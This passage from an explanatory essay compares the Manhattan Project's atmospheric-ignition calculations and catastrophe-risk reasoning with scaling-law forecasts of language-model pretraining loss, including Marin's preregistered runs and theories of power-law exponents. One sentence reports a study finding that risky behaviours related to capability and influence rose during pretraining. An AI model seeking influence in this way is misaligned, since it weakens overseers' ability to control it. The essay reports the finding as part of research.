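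Bethe gave that interview in 1991, nearly fifty years later. Teller was less categorical in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He said there was not the remotest possibility that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and emphasizing the earlier uncertainty made the bomb look safer by comparison. Still, his letter is the closest thing to a contemporary statement from one of the people who did the calculation. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report on the question in 1943. It would show how far the wartime argument matched the later one, but it remains unpublished.

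Some people at the test were less calm than Bethe. Fermi took joking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, briefly thought it had, because the flash lasted much longer than he had expected.

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton reportedly told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure turned out to be slightly less. Three in a million was therefore his threshold, though later accounts often mistake it for the calculated result. An addendum to Horgan's interview instead gives the number as one in three million.

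No known calculation could have produced such a figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no probability estimate in the 1946 report, nor any result from which to derive one. The safety factor is a ratio of two energy rates, so a factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and it was far too large.

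Buck may have misunderstood Compton. Kammen and colleagues suggest that one of them used "one in a million" as a figure of speech for "impossible", and that it somehow became three in a million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent is more inclined to believe Buck's account, because Compton apparently never corrected a published claim that he had risked humanity's survival. If Compton did say it, he was prepared to accept a considerable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths, even before counting future generations.

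Bethe objected to assigning ignition a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. He meant that the laws of physics determine whether the atmosphere can burn, and that they rule it out. This reasonably describes the calculation, but it leaves open how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

### Stars, an accelerator and a second calculation

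In March 1946, five months before the Los Alamos report, Bethe (1946) argued publicly from temperatures of millions of degrees rather than billions. A bomb contains so much casing and other inert material, which absorbs heat, that the air around it reaches only about a million degrees. Even at about 20 million degrees, the temperature at the centres of ordinary stars, the carbon in the sun would take millions of years to burn. Bethe calculated that at 20 million degrees the most likely reactions in water would replace at most one part in 10^26 of the energy lost to radiation.

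Bethe considered whether this result could be wrong because of an unknown resonance, an energy at which a nuclear reaction is unusually strong. He allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found the rate to be many powers of ten too low. The stars provided a check, since they contain the same elements as air and water, and a fast reaction would have used those elements up. He admitted that astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars also came from theory, and treated the comparison only as supporting evidence. He also said that anyone planning to test a much improved bomb would have to examine the question again.

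Physicists could eventually measure the missing cross-section safely, because firing nitrogen at nitrogen in an accelerator sets off only a few reactions at a time. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator for this purpose. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him and his colleagues directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was below the geometric value that Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Later measurements suggest that the cross-section is at most about one barn, which would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to at least 3.2.

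The Oak Ridge result was a component measurement, so it tested the ceiling without putting the atmosphere at risk. It also improved the calculation in a way that the bomb tests could not. Each test that did not ignite the air showed physicists that a bomb of that size was safe, but only after it had exploded. Even the 50-megaton explosion of 1961 did not show how close it had come to igniting the air.

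Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, raised the question again in 1975, when he cited Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned of an "ultimate catastrophe". Bethe replied that the claim was nonsense. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, published a more general analysis of the conditions any self-sustaining nuclear explosion in an atmosphere or an ocean would need, and whether the Earth could meet them. Kammen and colleagues quote their conclusion that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could be made to burn in this way "under any circumstances".

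Weaver and Wood also calculated that if the oceans had about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen), a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite them. That is 400,000 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded. The calculation showed how far the real world was from ignition, which a bare statement of impossibility would not. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so the second analysis was not entirely independent of the first group, but it appeared in a physics journal, where anyone could read and check it.

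### The chance that the argument is wrong

Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, worried about the underwater bomb test planned for 1946. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but wrote to Bethe that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen in new territory. More calculation of the same kind could not settle his concern that the calculation might have left something out.

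Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the condition that the argument is sound. But the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the situation, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. If A means that the argument is sound and X means that the disaster happens, then

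P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The calculation gives only P(X given A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10^-3 × 10^-3, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the calculated figure. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

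A very small probability is therefore of little use unless the argument behind it has an almost equally small chance of being wrong. *Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider as its test case, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference on global catastrophic risks, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Nobody can be confident that an argument's chance of being wrong is anywhere near that small.

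Experts making such arguments can calculate a limit on the risk correctly but misinterpret it. Kent describes a safety review for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, where some physicists feared that collisions might create an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole planet. The reviewers used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for 4.5 billion years, to put an upper limit on the risk. They said that one of their limits, about one in 10,000, still left a "comfortable margin of error", but that would be an appalling risk to take with the planet. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but still regarded the theoretical case for safety as compelling. A high upper limit does not mean that the risk is high, but anyone who relies on the limit alone has to ask whether they would accept a risk that large.

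For atmospheric ignition, Bethe would set P(X given A) at zero, since sound physics makes it impossible, so the whole risk comes from a possible flaw in the calculation. Both remaining numbers require judgement, and P(X given not A) is particularly hard to estimate because it means guessing the consequences of an unidentified mistake. The size of the safety margin helps with that estimate. A twofold error, like the one in the Castle Bravo forecast, could overturn a safety factor of 1.6 but would make no practical difference to Bethe's factor of 10^26. Most conceivable mistakes in Bethe's calculation would have left the atmosphere just as safe.

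A second argument also helps if it can survive the failure of the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The 1946 energy balance and Bethe's comparison with stars are nearly independent, since an error in the formula for X-ray losses at 100 billion degrees would not change the fact that stars burn slowly. But they share some nuclear theory, including Gamow's account of how charged nuclei react at low energies. A mistake there could weaken both arguments, so multiplying the two probabilities would understate the chance that both fail.

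## Training experiments that test predictions of pretraining loss

A developer can test a forecast of pretraining loss by training the larger model and measuring its loss. Like the Godiva experiment on the critical mass, this tests the whole system, and it can cost millions of dollars. The usual method is a scaling ladder, a series of models trained with the same recipe at increasing compute. Researchers fit the scaling law to the models trained with less compute, then measure its error on one trained with more.

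### The early forecasts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute. Some of these trends held over seven powers of ten. In the same year OpenAI, where most of the team worked, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and reported that its loss followed the earlier curve for another two powers of ten in compute, with only small deviations.

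In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion about how developers should use their compute, and tested it with a model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher's size and data and 1.94 for Chinchilla's, so it ranks the two models correctly, but the experiment mainly tested the advice to build smaller models and train them for longer.

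The best-known forecast of a loss is the one for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a law with compute as its only input to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss fell almost on the curve. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which had been kept out of the training data.

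Ten-thousand-fold is a very long extrapolation, but OpenAI showed the result as a point on a chart, without stating the error as a number or saying how much compute GPT-4 had used. It also published the forecast and the outcome together, so outsiders have to take its word that the forecast came first.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, discusses OpenAI's more recent measurements of loss on held-out code for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and takes them as evidence that pretraining is still lowering the loss. This trend doesn't test a scaling law's predictions, because a company that kept improving its recipe and data could produce it without any single scaling law being right.

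### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how to divide compute between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. By that result, a developer with 100 times as much compute should build a model 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents near 0.5, so the same developer should increase parameters and data about tenfold each.

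Developers followed Kaplan at first, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's twenty. According to Lourie and colleagues, this left the language models of those years under-trained.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and then removed its causes one at a time. They found three causes, all of which distorted the results for small models much more than for large ones.

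One cause of the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla was that Kaplan left two tables out of the parameter count. The first has an entry for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the second, which is similar, turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities at the end. Leaving them out hardly matters in a large model, since GPT-3's table holds less than half a per cent of its parameters. But a model with four layers of width 128 has about 0.8 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in a table of 50,000 tokens, so leaving the table out makes the model look about a ninth of its real size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to this alone.

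Another cause was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the model's parameters change only in small steps. Kaplan used a warm-up of the same length for every model. It took up only a small share of a large model's training run but could take up most of a small model's, so small models needed extra text to make up for it.

Kaplan used much the same training settings at every size, and they suited large models better than small ones. This too made the small models need more text than they should have.

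The three errors therefore biased the fit in the same direction. At small compute budgets, they made the best model look too small and its data requirement too large, while the estimates at large budgets were about right. A line fitted across these budgets showed parameters growing too fast with compute and data growing too slowly. After correcting the errors, Porian and colleagues got an exponent close to Hoffmann's.

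The 1943 critical-mass estimate was good because its errors cancelled, whereas the errors here added up. Repeating the runs would not have revealed them, just as repeating the experiments at Los Alamos would not have revealed the stray slow neutrons.

Kaplan's curve went on to fit GPT-3's loss even though the advice drawn from it was poor, because loss changes little when a developer gets the split between parameters and data somewhat wrong. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and about a fifth of the data, yet Hoffmann's formula makes its loss only 3 per cent higher. A forecaster can therefore predict loss to within a few per cent and still recommend a model several times too large.

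### Two fits to the same runs

Hoffmann and colleagues made three estimates of the best split. The outlier, an exponent of 0.46, came from fitting the full loss formula and turned out to be based on a mistake.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, did not have the original data, so they recovered the runs from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and refitted the formula. The published constants did not fit the recovered points well. The published error ranges were also far too narrow. Ranges that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind team later found that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit.

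The new fit was

L(N,D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The exponent for the best model size is now 0.366 / (0.348 + 0.366), or 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 482 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.348, or about 0.08, the same as in the original fit. The data penalty is 2085 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.366, or about 0.08, half its original value. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.82 gives 1.97, against 1.94 from the original constants. The new fit shifts about 0.1 from the data penalty to the irreducible loss, which barely changes the predicted loss near the fitted data.

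It shows further out. If a developer multiplied both the parameters and the tokens by 100, which takes 10,000 times the compute, the two penalties would shrink almost to nothing and the floor would make up nearly the whole loss:

| Parameters and tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 7 trillion and 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
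| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original constants imply that a model could reach a loss of 1.75 with 10,000 times Chinchilla's compute, but under the corrected constants, no amount of compute would get a model of this kind to that loss.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaplan's formula alongside Hoffmann's. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible loss, so it implies that unlimited parameters and data would bring the loss to zero and let a model always predict the next word with certainty. Nobody believes that, yet the formula described real models well over a wide range. A good fit to the training runs is therefore very weak evidence about the limit, and a researcher who wanted to use the irreducible loss as a bound would first have to say which formula it came from.

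### Forecasts published before the run

The most open tests come from Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena. Marin publishes its code, data and training logs. It also preregisters its large runs, meaning that it publishes the loss it expects before training starts. This prevents the most obvious way of making a scaling law look good, trying several fits after the run and showing only the one that worked.

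Will Held and the Marin community released Delphi, Marin's first ladder, in 2026. It ran from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. At each level of compute, the team trained models of several sizes to find the best one. It used the smaller models to forecast the loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast, extrapolated from 300 times less compute, was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

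This accuracy is an achievement that slowly changing losses don't fully explain. In Hoffmann's formula, a 300-fold increase in compute, ending at Chinchilla's level, lowers the loss from about 2.27 to 1.94. A forecast of no improvement would have been 17 per cent too high.

The next runs were harder to forecast because Marin switched to mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast loss of 2.252 for the first of these, a model with 129 billion parameters. The final loss was within 1 per cent of that, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). A model with 67 billion parameters, trained on ten times as much text, also came within 1 per cent of its target.

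In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, 25 times as many as the largest Delphi run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of how well the finished model would predict a standard collection of texts called Paloma. In early September Hall wrote that the run was "going almost boringly well" and matching the predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November.

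This run is a less clean test than Delphi because the team changed the training during the run. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists an update to the training data mix, a planned second phase with a different mix, and two increases in the length of text the model could process at once. Open Athena had expected to make improvements during the run, so it called its forecast a "lower bound on performance".

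A lower bound on performance is useful to someone paying for a model who wants to know it will be good enough. Anyone worried about harm would want an upper bound on what the model might be able to do, but the same improvements that make Open Athena's lower bound safe would push a model past an upper bound.

The forecasts also depend on training going to plan. In the weeks before the launch, Dial looked for unforeseen problems and found several. On about one run in ten, a calculation shared between chips went wrong once in every 10,000 steps, and part of the network collapsed. One setup trained smoothly at the normal learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Even then, the largest spike in the size of the adjustments was about six times the typical value. Raising the rate by 20% increased that to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700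 times.

Marin fixed these problems, and its two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had no sudden jumps in loss. But an older Marin model with 32 billion parameters, launched without careful tuning, had needed major changes partway through training. Loss formulas do not account for bugs, and the forecasts succeeded partly because engineers had spent weeks making sure that the large run would behave like the small ones.

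Errors of 0.2 to 1 per cent are much smaller than those of the nuclear calculations, where the 1945 critical mass was 43 per cent too high and the yield of Castle Bravo was more than twice the forecast. Part of the difference comes from what the percentages measure. In the original fit, 1.69 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is irreducible, so an error of 1 per cent in the whole loss is about 8 per cent of the part that training can still reduce. Lowering the loss by that much would take about 70 per cent more compute. Critical mass grows as the cube of the radius, so a small percentage error in the radius becomes a larger one in the mass. The physicists also calculated one quantity from measurements of others, whereas a scaling ladder extrapolates the loss itself. The extrapolation from small uranium spheres is a closer comparison, and it was 9 per cent too high. The loss forecasts do well even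 on that comparison, but the loss matters much less than a critical mass did.

### Badly tuned small models

Researchers would like to fit scaling laws to very small models because small runs take little compute. But according to Lourie and colleagues, a 2025 literature survey by Li and colleagues found that many published scaling laws were hard to reproduce, and that those fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

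Lourie and colleagues think most of the trouble comes from hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models of between 4 and 34 million parameters, checked them on models of up to 134 million, and tested them at 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, no law was visible. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

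Good settings are rare in small models. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations at random will miss all the good ones 72 per cent of the time in the smallest models, but only 27 per cent of the time at 134 million parameters. With 64 tries, the chance in the smallest models falls to about half a per cent. Too little tuning therefore makes the small models look worse than they are, by an amount that depends on luck, and the whole extrapolation depends on their results.

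Other choices mattered less. The team counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable law each time. Counting was a large part of the problem in the work on Kaplan because that work concerned how to split the compute, and the split is much more sensitive than the loss to small shifts in the curve. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made a larger difference than the counting method, cutting the squared error of the forecasts by 98 per cent.

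Models with 4 million parameters take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

### Small errors, long extrapolations

Extrapolating a long way is risky even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged far from it, where the forecast depends mostly on the irreducible loss. Estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely from sample to sample because the runs' losses were too far above it to determine its value.

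Besiroglu's correction had the same effect on the Chinchilla law, but those two results came from the same set of runs and differed because one of the fits was faulty. In this case the results differed only because the samples did, without any mistake. A researcher with a single sample would have seen one smooth curve and had no reason to doubt it.

The uncertainty can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared language models that rescale their internal numbers before each main operation ("pre-norm") with models that do so after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm was better at every size they trained. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves crossed, and post-norm was predicted to be better for models larger than any they had trained. When they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed better. The data were not enough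 to determine which assumption was right, so the prediction for large models depended on which one the researchers chose.

They recommend trusting a scaling law mainly near the data it was fitted to, and checking other evidence, such as how hard each design is to tune, before extrapolating far beyond that data. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout, and most developers now use pre-norm.

Physicists approaching a critical mass could add metal until their estimates of it converged. A developer can similarly add larger training runs to a series, and the forecast for the next run will improve. But these runs are so far from the lowest loss that scaling can approach that the estimate of that limit may stay poor for a long time.

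### Different text, different law

Each successful forecast so far concerned one recipe and one collection of training text, over a limited increase in compute. Within those limits the evidence is good, especially since some forecasts were made public in advance. Experiments show that the same scaling-law constants often do not hold when a developer changes the data.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 528 models on six collections of text, from ordinary web pages to pure computer code, and fitted a law to each. They found a simple rule for getting from one collection to another. If two models have the same size and the same number of training tokens but learn from different text, their losses L0 and L1 are related by

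L1 = K × (L0 − E0)^k + E1

where E0 and E1 are the irreducible losses for the two collections, and K and k are fitted constants. The rule compares only the part of each loss above its floor. If K and k were both 1, every collection would follow the same curve at a different height. In fact k ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from about 0.55 to 1.72, so the same increase in scale could bring a much larger improvement on one collection than on another. The rule held for models with 20 times the compute of any used in the fit, and as few as eight models trained on the new text were enough to apply it.

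So a developer does not have to start again with each new collection, but does have to train some models on it. A model's loss on one kind of text can also be a poor predictor of its loss on another. Models trained on web pages with little or no code improved less and less at predicting code as their loss on web pages fell. Extrapolated to unlimited size, they would still have predicted code much worse than models trained on code.

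Even on a single collection, an average can hide opposite changes. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) describes 255 models trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. As compute grew, average loss fell smoothly, while performance on different academic subjects converged and the gaps between regional varieties of English shifted according to how many people speak them. Risky behaviours related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, but adversarial ones did not.

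There may be more regularity across recipes than these results suggest. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends the formulas from the final loss to the whole course of training, and reports that they hold across network designs, training settings and kinds of data, including for models that handle images. If that is right, the loss curve has much the same shape in all these cases, but developers still need a ladder of smaller training runs to find the constants for a forecast.

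Even the shape of Hoffmann's formula can fail when conditions change enough. The formula assumes that every token is new to the model. It always gives a lower loss for a larger model, so it cannot describe overfitting, where a model too large for its data memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting other text. The formula also gives a loss of more than 400 for a model trained on a single token, although guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.

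Overfitting becomes a concern once developers run short of new text and train on the same text repeatedly. For this case, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, use a formula with an extra term for overfitting and another for the benefit of averaging the predictions of several models. With 5 trillion tokens of text, Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available. The new formula, extrapolated to 10^29 operations, gives nearly 7,000 times as many parameters, spread over a group of models.

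Vegesna and colleagues checked that their rule for choosing training settings still worked at 16 times the compute they fitted it on. But 10^29 operations is about 40,000 times the compute Marin used to train its 535-billion-parameter model. Nobody can yet train at that scale to test which of the two recommendations is closer.

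## Theories of why loss follows a power law

Anyone relying on a forecast for 10^29 operations needs a reason to think the formula still holds there. A theory could supply one by deriving the exponents and showing where the power law stops. Researchers, many of them physicists, have proposed several theories since 2020, but most of these theories explain exponents that had already been measured.

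### The dimension of the data

Photographs of faces contain millions of pixels, but a few dozen numbers, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light, might describe most of the differences between them. If d numbers are enough, the photographs lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible images. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that networks find such surfaces in images and text and use their parameters to divide the surfaces into patches.

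A network with N parameters can fit a linear approximation to each of about N patches of a d-dimensional surface. The width of each patch is proportional to 1/N^(1/d). The error of a linear approximation grows as the square of that width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. The loss above its floor therefore falls as a power law in N with exponent 4/d.

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial data. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate another network, which took between 2 and 19 numbers as input. The dimension measured inside the trained networks was close to 4 divided by the exponent, as the theory predicts.

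Language was a harder test for the theory. Kaplan's earlier experiments gave an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies a dimension of about 53, but the dimension measured in a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was at least 90. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is strictly a minimum for the exponent, and data with extra structure can be easier to learn than its dimension suggests. But a minimum of about 0.044 allows any larger exponent. The dimension within a single passage of text was only about 7, so text may not have a single dimension.

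Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, applied the same argument to the amount of training data, D. They also derived an exponent that does not depend on the data. When a small network learns from a great many examples, the remaining error comes from which examples it happened to see. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so the exponent is 1. Their experiments on images agreed. To their knowledge, nobody had shown this before in deep networks on realistic data, so the result counts as a prediction. But the networks in that test had only about a thousand parameters, and Bahri and colleagues think practical networks are closer to the other case, where the exponent depends on the data.

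### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. Suppose the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with the first n skills still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others, which happens with a total frequency proportional to 1/n^a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the loss above its floor falls as 1/N^a.

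In an artificial task with 500 subtasks, the network learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because it learned them at different times. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a model will acquire a skill by measuring how often the skill helps to predict the training text.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests the theory on real language using Pythia, a family of openly published models. The first six models gave a size exponent of 0.083, and the paper leaves out the seventh because it broke the trend. This exponent implies that skill frequencies fall off with a slope of −1.083. To check this, the paper sorts 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into clusters by the parameters each prediction depended on, and treats each cluster as a skill. The cluster sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty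 of 0.2 or more.

This is a weak test, because a slope between −1.04 and −1.44 would fit any size exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, and exponents in that range give very different forecasts. The exponent of 0.083, like Kaplan's 0.076, comes from a fit without an irreducible loss, although the theory includes one. Besiroglu's fit to the Chinchilla runs includes an irreducible loss and gives a size exponent of 0.348. Using ten times as many parameters removes 17 per cent of the loss that a larger model can still reduce if the exponent is 0.083, and 55 per cent if it is 0.348.

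The theory also links the size and data exponents. It assumes that a model must see a skill used some minimum number of times to learn it, so if the size exponent is *a*, the data exponent should be *a*/(1+*a*). For Besiroglu's size exponent of 0.348, this gives 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the skills model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

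### Too many concepts for the available space

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more concepts. These representations cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap and interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive an exponent from this crowding. When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in a space of m dimensions, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/m. The loss from interference should therefore be inversely proportional to the width m. This held in a small artificial model for a wide range of concept frequencies. When they suppressed superposition, so that the model represented only the most common concepts,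 the exponent again depended on the frequencies, much as in the skills theory.

Four families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, gave a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, and the Chinchilla results imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the theory's value of 1, though each is below it by about twice the stated error. The theory has no adjustable constant that could have produced this agreement, but the explanation came after the fact, since the Chinchilla exponent was already known and the open models already existed.

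In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) extend the argument to a complete formula. They add a term for the number of layers, also with an exponent of 1, and a term for training time, with an exponent of one third. The time exponent comes from softmax, the step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, the signal that drives further learning weakens in a way that hardly depends on the text. For a well-proportioned model, the formula gives an exponent of one third for both parameters and data. The two published fits for Chinchilla's data exponent are 0.28 and 0.37, one below and one above one third. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that still needs verification.

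### An exponent calculated from text

Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the data exponent from two properties of the training text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. Given n preceding tokens, the uncertainty above its floor is proportional to 1/n^γ. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The correlation between tokens n positions apart is proportional to 1/n^β.

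A model can learn a connection between tokens only if it is stronger than the coincidences in the training text, which have a typical size of 1/√D in a text of D tokens. The strength of a connection across n tokens falls as 1/n^β, so the longest distance a model can learn to use grows as D^(1/(2β)). Substituting that distance for n in the formula for uncertainty gives a loss above its floor proportional to 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

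For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the calculated exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained models on both collections, and the exponents of the loss curves agreed with the calculated ones within the error ranges over most of the data.

Of these theories, this one comes closest to predicting an exponent for language, because nobody adjusted a constant to fit the loss curve. It still depends partly on trained models. There are too many possible passages to measure γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from those models. Several network designs gave consistent values, which suggests that γ describes the text. The test covered connections across only a few tens of tokens and did not include the exponent for model size.

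Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found scaling laws in networks trained to predict random walks on graphs, even though the data had no power-law structure. This shows that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data, but not which mechanism is at work in language.

### What changes an exponent

Engineers designing a new reactor can look up cross-sections instead of measuring them again, and developers would like to reuse exponents in the same way. If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents stay fixed when the text changes, and only the coefficients (A and B in Hoffmann's formula) need to be measured again. But Cagnetta and colleagues expect the data exponent to change with the text.

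The six text collections that Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared fall in between. The constant k in their rule is also the ratio of two collections' exponents, so the exponents differed by at most 13 per cent, less than the coefficients did. But small differences in exponents matter in long extrapolations. If two collections start with the same reducible loss, but one has an exponent of 0.35 and the other an exponent 13 per cent higher, the second will have 27 per cent less reducible loss than the first after a thousandfold increase in scale.

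Bahri and colleagues found that adding noise to images changed the exponent considerably, but merging a hundred object categories into a few broad ones did not. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the classification task.

Changes to the network's design often seem to affect the exponent less. Sharma and Kaplan recall that transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, had similar exponents, and that their losses differed by a constant factor. Outside language, *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) describes networks that estimate the properties of magnetic systems. The data exponent was smaller for networks with one or two layers than for those with three to five, but it hardly rose beyond three layers.

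The evidence on optimizers conflicts. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. AdamW is a standard choice, and Muon is a newer one. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports a size exponent of 0.12 with plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon, both in a simplified model where only the last layer learns. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that loss falls more steeply with data under Muon than under a form of gradient descent in a language model with about 100 million parameters.

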